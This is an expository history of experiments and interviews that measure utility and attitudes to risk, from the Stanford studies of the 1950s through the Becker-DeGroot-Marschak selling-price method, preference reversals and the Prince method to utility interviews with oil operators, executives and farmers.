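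| Subject 1 | −18 to −15¢ | −11 to −10¢ | 11 to 12¢ | 14 to 18¢ |
| Subject 8 | −25 to −21¢ | −14 to −13¢ | 14 to 17¢ | 23 to 28¢ |
| Subject 9 | −35 to −29¢ | −12 to −11¢ | 16 to 18¢ | 43 to 50¢ |

According to Moscati, ten of the fifteen subjects had curves broadly like Subject 1's, convex for gains and concave for losses. Subject 1's utility rose by two units over the ten cents from −4 to 6 cents, and by another two units over the next five or six cents. Davidson and colleagues compared this shape to a miniature version of Friedman and Savage's wiggly curve. Two subjects, including Subject 9, showed the opposite pattern, and the other three had nearly straight curves.

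The measured utilities predicted some choices that expected payoffs did not. Subject 1, for example, chose between [−4¢, E, x] and [6¢, E, 11¢]. The first gamble has the higher expected payoff only if x is more than 21 cents, but his utility curve implied that he would choose it whenever x was at least 18. His choices agreed with the curve. This is better evidence for expected utility theory than Mosteller and Nogee had, because the experimenters stated exactly which answers would count against the theory.

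Davidson and colleagues then invited some subjects back a few days to several weeks later. Moscati, drawing on the 1957 book, says that nine of ten subjects had very similar curves in both sessions. According to the 1955 report, eight people returned, and seven of them gave substantially consistent answers. Two of the eight came back twice, making ten repeat sessions, so Moscati's figure of ten may refer to sessions rather than people.

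The new bounds overlapped the old ones in 42 of 48 comparisons between sessions. Wide bounds overlap easily, but in 23 of the comparisons the old and new bounds were identical to the cent. Four of the six failures came from one foreign student who had some difficulty with the language.

Once the experimenters had a subject's utilities, they could also measure the probability he attached to other events. They used a die that could land on only four sides. If q is the probability a subject attaches to one side, then [d, q, −4¢] has an expected utility of 3q − (1 − q), and [c, q, 6¢] has an expected utility of −3q + (1 − q). These are equal only if q is 0.25. By adjusting one of the sums until the subject switched from one gamble to the other, the experimenters could put bounds on q. They tried this with seven subjects, using three different sets of sums for each, and five gave consistent answers.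 Four of the five attached a probability below 0.25 to the side, and the average for the five was about 0.21. Davidson and colleagues included these results mainly to illustrate the method, but the results show how an experimenter can separate utilities from distorted probabilities.

### Measuring the utility of records

Davidson and colleagues listed several faults in their own procedure. Each question depended on earlier answers, so the experimenter had to calculate during the session, and subjects could notice that he was looking for the point at which they would switch. The experimenter also knew which answers would confirm the theory. Different subjects received different offers, which might explain some of the differences between their curves. The procedure suits only outcomes that come in fine gradations, because the experimenter has to find outcomes with particular utilities rather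 than measure the utilities of outcomes chosen in advance.

Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, tried to remove these faults. They asked seven music students at Stanford to choose between even-chance gambles whose outcomes were long-playing records, such as a Bach cantata or Grofé's *Grand Canyon Suite*. Each student first ranked six records. For 35 pairs of gambles, the ranking alone does not determine which gamble is better, and the experimenters presented all 35 in random order.

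If a student chooses [x, E, y] over [z, E, w], then u(x) + u(y) must be at least as large as u(z) + u(w). The 35 choices give 35 such inequalities, and usually no set of utilities satisfies them all. Davidson and Suppes therefore allowed for a threshold, θ, below which a student might not notice a difference:

u(x) + u(y) + θ ≥ u(z) + u(w).

They used linear programming, which minimizes a quantity subject to linear inequalities, to find the smallest θ that made the inequalities consistent and a set of utilities that satisfied them. They required the utilities of neighboring records to differ by at least one unit, because otherwise θ could be reduced just by shrinking the scale.

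This procedure produces utilities for anyone, however erratic, because any set of choices fits if θ is large enough. The only real test was therefore whether the utilities could predict new choices. Davidson and Suppes measured two overlapping sets of six records in separate sessions, combined the results into one curve, and used it to predict 55 choices per student in a third session. Of the 385 choices, the curve predicted 133 correctly and 55 incorrectly, and 197 were too close to predict. The rankings alone gave 90 correct predictions and 46 incorrect ones. The utilities therefore gave more predictions, and a slightly larger share were correct (71 percent against 66).

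The main problem was that the students' preferences were unstable. Only one of the seven made transitive choices between the records across all three sessions. When Davidson and Suppes ignored the threshold and predicted every choice they could, they got 48 of this student's 55 choices right, but they did equally well for one of the other six.

Moscati suggests that the students probably found the records too similar. The students' own remarks point at least as much to changing tastes. One had heard some Handel sonatas the night before and found them wonderful, so her opinion of the Handel record was "in a state of flux". Another decided halfway through a session that she now preferred Bernstein's *Wonderful Town* to the Grofé. A third claimed to use a numerical system to keep his choices consistent, but his choices required a threshold above zero in both sessions where he used it.

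### A threshold that respects money

The threshold has an absurd consequence when the outcomes are sums of money. Suppose the procedure gives a subject utilities of 50 for a gain of 50 cents, 46 for a gain of 45, −58 for a loss of 48 and −60 for a loss of 50, with θ = 7. He is offered [50¢, E, −48¢] and [45¢, E, −50¢]. The first gamble is better whether or not E occurs. But its utilities add up to −8 and those of the second to −14, and because the difference of 6 is less than θ, the model predicts that he will sometimes choose the second.

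Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, solved this problem by multiplying instead of adding. Suppose [x, E, y] has the better top prize and [z, E, w] the better bottom prize. A person who chooses the first gains u(x) − u(z) in one case and gives up u(w) − u(y) in the other. Suppes and Walsh required only that

η × [u(x) − u(z)] ≥ u(w) − u(y),

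where η is the smallest number, 1 or greater, that makes all of a subject's choices consistent. If η is 1.4, he always chooses a gamble whose advantage is more than 1.4 times its disadvantage, and may go either way when the two are closer. A gamble that is worse in both cases has no advantage to multiply, so the model never predicts that anyone will choose it. And because η limits a ratio of utility differences, it does not depend on the zero or unit of the scale. Suppes and Walsh could therefore compare how finely different people discriminate.

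They tested eight sailors from Moffett Field, a nearby air base, using sums from a loss of 39 cents to a gain of 42 cents. The values of η ranged from 1.0 to 1.9. Of 560 later choices, the model predicted 128 correctly and 53 incorrectly. It made no definite prediction for the other 379.

When η was ignored, the utilities gave 306 correct predictions and 222 wrong ones. Expected payoffs gave 257 correct and 191 wrong, with many more ties. Suppes and Walsh found a statistically significant advantage for the utilities, due mainly to one sailor whose choices they predicted unusually well. But excluding ties, the utilities were right about 58 percent of the time and expected payoffs about 57 percent. The model also implied that sailors would choose the better gamble more often as its advantage approached the limit set by η, but the data did not support this.

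### A utility of gambling

The 1954 experiment tried to cancel out any pleasure or displeasure in gambling. Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, tried to measure it, using the same eight sailors and eight Stanford students. They offered each person an even-chance gamble between x and y or a sure sum, and varied the sure sum until they found the point of indifference, z. They defined the utility of gambling as

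z − (x + y)/2.

If someone values an even chance of 40 cents or nothing at 23 cents, its utility of gambling for that person is 3 cents, the amount above its expected payoff of 20 cents. The experimenters measured 27 gambles per person and plotted the results on a contour map, with expected payoff on one axis and the difference between the two payoffs on the other. They then predicted that people would choose whichever gamble had the higher sum of expected payoff and utility of gambling.

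This quantity is the risk premium with its sign reversed, so it does not isolate the pleasure of gambling. Anyone with a curved utility function will have a utility of gambling in this sense, even if gambling itself gives no pleasure. Royden and colleagues acknowledged this, crediting the economist Jacob Marschak with the proof. A gamble's certainty equivalent is its expected payoff plus its utility of gambling, and a person who maximizes expected utility always prefers the gamble with the higher certainty equivalent. The new hypothesis also allows behavior that expected utility theory rules out, such as the choices of an optimist who values every gamble at its better prize.

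The method predicted the sailors' choices significantly better than expected payoffs did, and the students' choices significantly worse. This comparison did not include three students who had consistently chosen by expected payoff, so it probably understates how well that rule predicted the students' choices. Suppes and Walsh's non-linear model predicted the sailors' choices better than the utility of gambling did.

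Nobody disliked every gamble, and only two people, both students, liked every one. Nine of the sixteen strongly preferred some gambles with a large expected loss to losing the same average amount for sure. One sailor was indifferent between a sure loss of 2 cents and a gamble between winning 4 cents and losing $5. If these likes and dislikes come even partly from feelings about gambling itself, offering two gambles together will not reliably cancel those feelings out, although the 1954 design assumed it would.

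### Cents and serious stakes

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook that soon became a standard reference, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called the 1954 experiment "the most elegant in the area". But as Moscati reports, they doubted that anyone could replicate its utility measurements or apply them outside the laboratory. They still thought such experiments worthwhile for discovering whether the axioms hold under any conditions at all. In 1958, Daniel Ellsberg and Kenneth Arrow also pointed out that the results might not extend to larger sums.

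The curves support this doubt. Subject 1's curve bends sharply between a loss of 18 cents and a gain of 18 cents. If it were a small piece of a curve for his total wealth, the bends should have moved whenever his wealth changed, even by the price of a lunch. Yet several subjects had exactly the same bounds days or weeks later. The curves seem more likely to describe how people felt about winning and losing small sums in a game, and may reveal little about how they would insure a house or invest their savings.

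Suppes agreed that more was needed. At a conference in 1961 he called the experimental work "entirely too fragile" to support the large claims that people sometimes made for utility theory. He wanted researchers to measure utility where people make "weighty and significant decisions", and predicted that operations researchers in government and industry would soon do so.

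## The single-response sequential method, 1963 to 1964, and its later tests

Mosteller and Nogee needed a great many offers to find the win that a subject accepted half the time. If a subject would accept a bet half the time in the long run, twenty offers estimate that rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and a hundred offers with a standard error of 5. The experimenter needs such an estimate for several wins to get one point on the utility function, and the subject may tire or change his mind over so many offers.

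The psychologist Gordon Becker, the statistician Morris DeGroot and the economist Jacob Marschak wanted to find a point on a person's utility curve from a single answer. In *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), they had subjects name the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble. Each price gives the experimenter the utility of one sum of money, and that sum then becomes a prize in later gambles. The 1954 Stanford experiment also used this kind of chaining. The 1964 procedure is a certainty equivalence method, in which the experimenter fixes the gamble and the person states the sure outcome that matches it.

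### Models of inconsistent choice

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak were already interested in people who choose differently when the same offer is repeated. *Probabilising the Consumer*, a history of the subject, credits the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen with the first definition of probabilistic preference, in 1936, and describes how Marschak and his co-authors tried to axiomatize the idea in the 1950s. In *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior* (1963), the three men compared several models that predict how often a person will choose each option, rather than which one he will choose. They worked out what some of these models imply for the frequencies and how to test statistically whether data fit.

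In one kind of model, based on Duncan Luce's work, each gamble has a strength that rises with its expected utility, and the probability that a person chooses it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the gambles offered. In another kind, the person's utility function shifts from moment to moment, but he always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility at that moment.

A set of three gambles can distinguish the two kinds of model. Let A and B be any two gambles, and let C be a coin toss that decides whether the person plays A or B. The expected utility of C is the average of the other two. If the person's utility function shifts, the best gamble will sometimes be A and sometimes B, but C can never beat both, so he should never choose it. In Luce's kind of model, he will sometimes choose C. If A has a strength of 3, B of 1 and C of 2, for example, he will choose C a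 third of the time. Later in 1963, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak reported an experiment on models of this sort in *An Experimental Study of Some Stochastic Models for Wagers*.

An experimenter who asks for a single price doesn't need choice frequencies, but can't measure how much the person's choices vary when the same gamble is offered repeatedly. Khaw and colleagues later used such variation to explain caution over small stakes.

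### Twelve prices

Take two sums of money, a and b, with b the larger. Set u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1, and pick a probability p other than one half. The subject first prices the gambles [a, p, b] and [b, p, a]. Call the two prices x₁ and x₂. If each price is the gamble's certainty equivalent, then

u(x₁) = 1 − p and u(x₂) = p.

The experimenter now has four sums of known utility. Any two of them make two gambles, because either sum can be the one with probability p. The six pairs make twelve gambles, and the subject has already priced two, which leaves ten. The theory fixes the expected utility of all ten, so each price the subject gives is another sum of known utility.

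The table shows this for a = 0, b = $1 and p = 0.25, so x₁ has a utility of 0.75 and x₂ has a utility of 0.25. Someone who cares only about expected payoffs will price every gamble at its utility in dollars. The last column gives the prices set by an imaginary person whose utility is also linear in money, but who treats a 0.25 chance of the better prize as 0.35 and a 0.75 chance as 0.65. His x₁ is 65 cents and his x₂ is 35 cents.

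| Gamble | Utility if the theory holds | Price from the person who distorts probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| [x₂, p, a] | 0.0625 | 12.25¢ |
| [x₁, p, a] | 0.1875 | 22.75¢ |
| [a, p, x₂] | 0.1875 | 22.75¢ |
| [x₁, p, x₂] | 0.3750 | 45.50¢ |
| [b, p, x₂] | 0.4375 | 57.75¢ |
| [a, p, x₁] | 0.5625 | 42.25¢ |
| [x₂, p, x₁] | 0.6250 | 54.50¢ |
| [b, p, x₁] | 0.8125 | 77.25¢ |
| [x₂, p, b] | 0.8125 | 77.25¢ |
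| [x₁, p, b] | 0.9375 | 87.75¢ |

Two pairs of gambles serve as consistency checks. Both [x₁, p, a] and [a, p, x₂] have a utility of p(1 − p), so the subject should give them the same price. When the original gambles replace x₁ and x₂, the subject gets b only if two chance events occur, one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The two gambles differ only in the order of these events. For a similar reason, [b, p, x₁] and [x₂, p, b] should have the same price.

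These checks catch careless answers but not systematic distortions of probability. For example, if a subject prices x₂ at 35 cents by mistake and everything else at its expected payoff, he will ask 19 cents for [x₁, p, a] but 26 cents for [a, p, x₂]. The person in the last column passes both checks exactly, because he distorts the two probabilities in the same way whichever comes first.

His other prices expose the distortion, because the experimenter would have to assign a utility of 0.5625 to 42.25 cents but only 0.375 to 45.5 cents, as if the subject liked the larger sum less. The ten gambles together can therefore reveal a distortion that Mosteller and Nogee's simple bets could not, provided that the subject's prices are steady enough for such a dip to stand out. If they aren't, the experimenter can ask more questions, since the twelve sums now available make another 120 gambles.

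### The selling-price rule

All this depends on the subject naming his true minimum price. A subject who thought he was bargaining would start high, as sellers ordinarily do. Becker and colleagues therefore used a rule that removes any advantage in exaggerating. It is now known as the selling-price method, or the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method. The subject owns a gamble and states a price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the subject sells at the offered price, not his own. If it is lower, he keeps the gamble and plays it.

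Suppose a gamble is worth 40 cents to him. If he states 50 cents, the exaggeration matters only when the offer falls between 40 and 50. At an offer of 45 cents, he keeps a gamble worth 40 when he could have had 45. If he states 30 cents, the understatement matters only when the offer falls between 30 and 40. At an offer of 35 cents, he sells a gamble worth 40 to him for 35. For every other offer, he gets what he would have got by stating 40. So a false price can leave him worse off but never better off, however likely each offer is.

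The rule works because the stated price decides only whether he sells, not what he receives. William Vickrey had used the same principle in 1961 for an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021), in *Prince*, quote an even earlier example, a 1797 letter in which Goethe offered an epic poem to a Berlin publisher named Vieweg. Goethe left his demand with a third party in a sealed note. If Vieweg offered less, there would be no deal, and if he offered more, he would pay only the amount in the note. Vieweg therefore had every reason to offer what the poem was worth to him.

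Under the rule, a subject does best by stating his true price, but he loses little by misstating it slightly. Suppose offers are spread evenly between nothing and a dollar. A subject who asks 50 cents for a gamble worth 40 cents to him misses a profitable sale one time in ten, and loses 5 cents on average when he does. His exaggeration therefore costs him half a cent on average. An error of 20 cents would cost him 2 cents. He may not notice such losses, let alone learn from them.

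Becker and colleagues tried the method on two students at Yale, with payoffs of up to $1. Their prices became more consistent with expected utility theory as the sessions went on. The students may have been discovering how much they liked the gambles, learning how the selling rule worked, or remembering and matching their earlier numbers. Only the first two would make the later utility curves more accurate, and two subjects are too few to tell which explanation is right.

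### Prices that contradict choices

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic soon found that people's selling prices can disagree with their choices. For example, the gambles [$4, 0.99, −$1] and [$16, 0.33, −$2] have almost the same expected payoff, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the first when they see the two together but ask more for the second when they price them separately. If a price is a certainty equivalent, this is impossible under the theory, because the preferred gamble must have the higher certainty equivalent.

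Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments on 261 male undergraduates. The students named selling prices in some experiments and buying prices in others. Some students played the gambles for real, while others earned an hourly wage. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the other gamble higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Two years later, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino and found the same pattern. The players there chose among bets, watched a dealer spin a roulette wheel, and then priced bets under the selling-price rule.

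Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by how people process the information. Someone who has to answer in dollars starts from the dollar amount of the prize, $16, and adjusts it downward for the poor chance of winning, but not far enough. Someone who only has to choose pays more attention to the chance of winning.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work, or at least its relevance to economics. They listed possible flaws, including weak incentives and subjects who thought they were bargaining. In 1979 they reported experiments designed to remove these flaws, but the reversals persisted. Subjects who had chosen the safer gamble put a higher price on the other about 70 percent of the time when their pay depended on their answers, compared with 56 percent when it did not.

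These reversals affect the numbers that Becker and colleagues collected. If a person with linear utility asks 35 cents for a 0.25 chance of a dollar because he focuses on the dollar, the experimenter records a utility of 0.25 for 35 cents, and the person appears attracted to risk. The 35 cents then becomes a prize in six of the next ten gambles, so the error carries into later measurements. A utility function that belonged to the person would not change with the procedure, but James notes that the same people can look risk-averse when they bid in an auction and attracted to risk when they name prices under the selling-price rule.

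Inexperience may explain some of the trouble. James found that subjects who made offers that some other offer would always have matched or beaten also tended to depart furthest from expected payoffs, and suggests that early departures are errors rather than attitudes to risk. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, let subjects watch gambles being played before they made any decisions, and the reversals disappeared. Wedell and Böckenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, found that the effect was weaker when people thought of playing a gamble 10 or 100 times than when they thought of playing it once. The Yale students' improvement fits this evidence, which suggests that an experimenter should discard the first session's prices, or at least not build later questions on them.

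### When an honest price is not the best price

Edi Karni and Zvi Safra raised a different problem in 1987. They proved that if a person's preferences violate the independence axiom, the selling-price rule may not reveal his certainty equivalents, even if he understands it perfectly. The argument above took the possible offers one at a time, but the subject names his price before the offer is drawn. Each price he might name therefore gives him one large gamble, made up of the random offer and the gamble he is selling. Without independence, the price that makes the large gamble best need not be his certainty equivalent for the gamble he is selling.

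A person who dislikes uncertainty might value a gamble by taking its worst payoff and adding each step up to a higher payoff, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. He would value [$1, 0.5, 0] at 25 cents, so he would rather have 30 cents for sure. Suppose he sells this gamble under the rule, with an offer equally likely to be 30 cents or 80 cents.

If he states his true value of 25 cents, he will sell at either offer, so he faces [80¢, 0.5, 30¢], which he values at 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 42.5 cents. If he states 35 cents, he will sell only at 80 cents and otherwise play the gamble. That gives him a half chance of 80 cents, a quarter chance of a dollar and a quarter chance of nothing. He has a 0.75 chance of at least 80 cents and a 0.25 chance of the further 20, so the value is 0.5625 × 80 + 0.0625 × 20 = 46.25 cents. He therefore does better by asking more than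 the gamble is worth to him. The 30 cents appealed to him because it was certain, but it is no longer certain when a random draw decides whether he gets it.

This example works only if he combines the two stages of chance into one. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice* presents the rule as a list of separate choices, one for each possible offer, from which the experimenter will pick one at random to carry out. A person who treats each line as the only one that counts will prefer 30 cents to the gamble on that line, and so will reveal his true value. This requires only that he avoid choosing a worse line over a better one, not that he satisfy expected utility theory. So Karni and Safra's result limits what experimenters can assume, but it is a problem for the method only if people combine the stages.

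It also can't fully explain preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic observed them among students who were paid by the hour. No random draw followed from the prices these students gave, so they had no large gamble to think about.

A taste for gambling itself is also a problem for the method. *Experimental Evidence for Attractions to Chance* argues that the selling-price rule yields a correct certainty equivalent only when people get no pleasure or tension from chance. Royden and colleagues' sailors gave up expected money to keep gambling, which suggests that this assumption is not safe.

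### A card worth two dollars

When subjects put strange prices on gambles, experimenters cannot be sure whether the subjects have strange preferences or have misunderstood the task. In 2014, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott separated these explanations by removing the gamble. They gave each subject a card that they would redeem for $2, and let the subject sell it under the selling-price rule. The card was worth $2 to anyone, whatever their attitude to risk, so the only sensible price was $2.

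About one subject in six named a price within 5 cents of $2. Fewer than a third did so with a second card, after seeing the first result. Cason and Plott concluded that many of the others thought a seller receives the price he names. Under that rule, asking for more than $2 would make sense.

This result casts doubt on the 1964 method. A subject who asks $2.50 for $2 would probably overprice a gamble too, and the experimenter would mistake this for a taste for risk. The consistency checks might not help, since a subject who exaggerates in the same way throughout could pass them. But Cason and Plott's subjects had only written instructions and very little practice, so their errors came as much from how the rule was explained as from the rule itself.

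### How a subject can game the sequence

Chaining gives subjects an incentive to overstate their selling prices, which the selling-price rule does not remove. The proof that honesty is best applies to each gamble on its own, but in the 1964 sequence a higher price for one gamble leads to a larger prize in a later one.

Suppose a subject who cares only about expected payoffs owns [$1, 0.25, 0], which is worth 25 cents to him, and offers are spread evenly up to a dollar. If he asks 50 cents, he loses about 3 cents on average on that question. But the experimenter then takes x₂ to be 50 cents and uses it in six of the next ten gambles. If the subject prices those honestly and the experimenter pays him for every question, he gains about 34 cents in all. If the experimenter instead pays him for just one question, drawn at random at the end, the expected gain and loss shrink in the same proportion,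 so he still profits from overstating his first price.

In 1986, Glenn Harrison pointed out this weakness of adaptive experiments, in which earlier answers shape later questions. The two Yale students could exploit it without working out the sums above, as long as they noticed that their own prices came back as prizes.

One response is to make the link between answers and later questions too complicated to exploit. In Toubia, Johnson and colleagues' *An Adaptive Method of Eliciting Time and Risk Parameters*, a computer chooses each question for the information it is likely to yield, given the person's previous answers and what is known about other people. Johnson and colleagues observe that subjects can't work out how to profit from lying under such a system, but for the same reason they can't see for themselves that honesty is in their interest, and have to trust the experimenter.

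### Sealed envelopes

Johnson and colleagues' own solution, called Prince, selects the question that will count before the subject answers any. Each subject first draws a sealed envelope containing a slip that describes one choice, with both options written out. The subject then gives the experimenter instructions for every choice the envelope might contain. At the end, the experimenter opens the envelope and carries out the instruction that applies. The subject's answers can't change what is in the envelope, so he can't gain by inflating an early one.

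In their first experiment, thirty students in Rotterdam received a university mug, and each drew one of 50 envelopes. The slip in each envelope offered a choice between keeping the mug and giving it up for a sum between nothing and €10. The students wrote down a threshold, and the experimenters gave them the money for the mug if the sum in the envelope was at least that high. For a perfectly rational subject, Prince is equivalent to the selling-price rule, but the subject already holds the envelope containing his one real choice. In the usual version of the rule, the experimenter draws only a price, which can make the situation feel like haggling.

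In 119 lists of choices between an object and rising sums of money, only one contained a switch in the wrong direction, whereas Johnson and colleagues put the usual rate in comparable studies at 10 percent. Another test looked for preference reversals with the gambles [€4, 0.97, €0] and [€16, 0.31, €0]. Of 80 students, 11 percent showed the usual reversal and 7 percent the opposite one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 11 percent is far below Grether and Plott's 70 percent, but it comes from a single pair of gambles.

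Students who owned a mug still asked €4.99 for it on average, while students who did not own one treated it as equivalent to €3.19. If the same is true of gambles, a selling price will exceed the certainty equivalent even when everyone understands the rule.

Johnson and colleagues then compared Prince with the standard practice of drawing one question for payment at the end. One test offered two gambles in a layout that hid the fact that one was plainly better. Subjects saw the pair twice and picked the worse gamble an average of 1.42 times under the standard practice and exactly 1 time under Prince, which is the average that random choice would produce. In another test, choices under Prince were closer than those under the standard practice to the choices of people who had faced only one decision, though two other payment schemes came closer still. Each group had about 25 people, and the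 method's inventors ran the tests, so they reasonably ask for trials by outsiders.

Prince also made it possible to pay people honestly in a chained measurement of utility. Johnson and colleagues used the tradeoff method, in which a subject states the sum r₁ that makes [r₁, p, g] as good as [r₀, p, G], where r₀, g and G are fixed sums and G is larger than g. He next states the r₂ that makes [r₂, p, g] as good as [r₁, p, G], and so on. Under expected utility theory,

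p × [u(r₁) − u(r₀)] = (1 − p) × [u(G) − u(g)],

and the right-hand side is the same in every question, so the sums r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are equally spaced in utility. This remains true if the subject replaces p and 1 − p with distorted weights, as long as he uses the same weights each time.

The experimenters could not know which sums the subjects would name, so they had to guess which choices to put in the envelopes. They picked nine of the 80 subjects to play for real money. For eight of them, the subject's answers determined the choice, and the ninth decided on the spot. Random answers would have earned these nine about €58 each on average, and the subjects knew they could win more than €3,000.

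Concave curves outnumbered convex ones in all three sets of questions, by 37 to 13, 29 to 12 and 21 to 14, but the bends were slight. About a fifth of the subjects had perfectly straight curves. Johnson and colleagues fitted a standard formula in which 0 means a straight line and 1 means Bernoulli's logarithm, and the median subject's value was 0.04. A second group of 54 students answered the same questions hypothetically. Their answers were noisier, but their curves were broadly similar.

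Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the caution people show at moderate stakes comes from something other than the utility of money, such as how they weigh probabilities. If so, a certainty equivalence method that uses the probabilities unadjusted will include this caution in the utility curve, even if people state their prices honestly.

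## Utility interviews with managers and farmers, 1960 to 1974

In 1961 Suppes asked for measurements of utility in decisions that matter. C. Jackson Grayson had already made some by interviewing oil and gas operators about drilling wells, and had published their utility curves in 1960. Over the next decade other researchers interviewed executives and farmers. Many of them took expected utility theory for granted and wanted to help people apply it rather than test it.

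The laboratory work was of little use for advising managers. Fishburn remarked in 1968 that most of the theories psychologists had tested were not very good at predicting choices, and that managers' problems are more complex than the experimental ones and do not repeat. The aim was also changing from predicting choices to guiding them. In 1969 Hammond, who taught quantitative methods at Harvard Business School, told actuaries that the task was to define the "desired risk-taking attitude" and build it into the decision.

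Unlike Mosteller and Nogee, the interviewers could not pay people according to their answers, because the questions concerned thousands or millions of dollars, and they could not put the same question to a busy executive dozens of times. But they could ask about sums large enough for a person's attitude to risk to matter, which answered the doubt about small stakes. Where incomes are low, researchers can offer serious stakes and pay them out. Binswanger (1980), in *Attitudes toward risk*, offered real gambles to 330 people in rural India, and the largest payoffs exceeded an unskilled laborer's monthly income.

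### Splitting the range in half

Howard Raiffa described an interview procedure in his textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968), and Robert Schlaifer, his colleague at Harvard Business School, also taught it. *Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1982) calls it midpoint chaining. It is a certainty equivalence method that uses only even chances, which most people find easier to think about than a probability such as 0.35.

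Before presenting any gambles, the interviewer agrees with the client on what the decision is about, how to measure its outcomes, and what range of outcomes the utility curve has to cover. He also asks her general questions, such as whether more is always better and whether she would usually give up some money to avoid a risk. Her answers limit the shapes the curve can take.

Suppose a decision could leave the client with anything from 0 to 100, in thousands of dollars. Her true utility is the square root of x/100, but the interviewer does not know this. He sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1 and asks what sure sum she finds as good as the gamble [100, 0.5, 0]. She says at once that she prefers 40 to the gamble and the gamble to 10. After a few more comparisons she settles on 25. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so u(25) = 0.5.

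Her answer divides the range into two intervals, 0 to 25 and 25 to 100, that are equally wide in utility. The interviewer then splits each interval the same way.

| Gamble | Expected payoff | Expected utility | Her certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| [100, 0.5, 0] | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| [25, 0.5, 0] | 12.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| [100, 0.5, 25] | 62.5 | 0.75 | 56.25 |
| [56.25, 0.5, 6.25] | 31.25 | 0.5 | 25 |

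The last row checks the client's consistency. The even gamble between 6.25 and 56.25 has an expected utility of 0.5, which she has already assigned to 25, so she must give 25 again.

The interviewer then draws a smooth curve through the points and uses it for the real decision. Suppose the client must choose between a sure 40 and a contract that pays 81 with a probability of 0.7 and 9 otherwise, and the interviewer has not asked her about either option. On the curve, 81 and 9 have utilities of about 0.9 and 0.3, so the contract's expected utility is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. This is the utility of about 52, so the client should prefer the contract.

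Besides carelessness, this check can reveal that a client doesn't weight the two outcomes of an even gamble equally. Suppose another client's utility is linear in money, but he gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of only 0.4. He answers 40, then 16 and 64. For the even gamble between 16 and 64 he answers 35.2, but the check requires 40. The answers fail the check for any fixed weight between 0 and 1 other than one half. But an interviewer who sees 35 where he expected 40 may well assume that the client was imprecise and ask him to reconsider. If the client changes his answer to 40, the interviewer loses his only sign of the distortion and records a concave curve for someone whose utility is linear.

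### Oil drillers and executives

Grayson instead read each operator a series of hypothetical drilling deals, asked whether he would accept or reject each one today, and looked for the probability of success at which the operator was indifferent between the two. This is a probability equivalence method in which the sure outcome is always to stay out of the deal. Carl Spetzler, a decision analyst at the Stanford Research Institute, examined Grayson's study and several later ones in a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

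Spetzler noticed that nearly all the operators' probabilities were multiples of 0.05. This rounding matters little in the middle of the scale but a great deal near the ends. If u(0) = 0 and an operator is indifferent between accepting and declining a gamble with probability p of success, the loss must be p/(1 − p) times as bad as the gain is good. Moving from 0.5 to 0.55 raises this ratio from 1 to about 1.2, but moving from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 9 to 19. Grayson knew that small errors of this kind scattered his points widely, and that the operators had answered quickly. He had time to let only one of them, Bill Beard, see and correct his own curve.

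Ralph Swalm's study of about 100 executives (1966) and Paul Green's study of 16 businessmen at a large chemical company aimed to describe attitudes to risk rather than to give advice. According to Spetzler, neither man gave his subjects a visual aid for judging probabilities or tried to resolve inconsistencies in their answers. Both also used chaining, and Spetzler suspected that the accumulated errors explained some of the strange shapes in the published curves, because he had never met an executive who deliberately chose a curve that bent back and forth.

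Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978), in *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, reexamined 30 published curves, including thirteen of Swalm's and ten of Grayson's. The most common shape was convex for losses and concave for gains, which implies risk seeking for losses and risk aversion for gains. Ten of Swalm's thirteen executives had curves of this shape, compared with only one of the eight oil operators whose curves Fishburn and Kochenberger could classify. Most curves were also steeper for losses than for gains, with a median ratio of about 4.8.

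For four of Grayson's ten operators, the curve changed shape at a substantial loss instead of at zero, possibly because a driller regards some dry holes as a normal expense. Fishburn and Kochenberger warn that the 30 curves are not a random sample. Grayson and Swalm also asked different questions, which may partly explain the contrast between operators and executives.

### Farmers

A farmer who owns his land makes large, risky decisions and bears the losses himself, so his utility is clearly the one that matters. Albert Halter and Gerald Dean published curves for a grain farmer, an orchard farmer and a college professor. The grain farmer's and professor's curves had the shape common among Swalm's executives. The orchard farmer's curve consisted of two straight lines that met at zero, and the line for losses was four times as steep. He would therefore choose among gains by expected payoff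 alone, but would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 only if he stood to win at least $4,000.

Officer and Halter (1968), in *Utility Analysis in a Practical Setting*, compared three ways of measuring farmers' utility, judging each by its usefulness in the field and how accurately it predicted the farmers' practical decisions. In one, farmers gave certainty equivalents for even-chance gambles, as in Raiffa's interview. In another, they matched one even-chance gamble with another, as in the Stanford experiments. Expected utility predicted the farmers' decisions more accurately than expected profit did. This was a harder test than most laboratory studies set, because the farmers made these decisions in running their farms, not to satisfy an experimenter.

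Officer and Halter also derived utility functions at two points in time. An adviser needs to know how quickly a utility function goes out of date. This matters less in the laboratory, where the function only has to stay accurate until the experiment ends.

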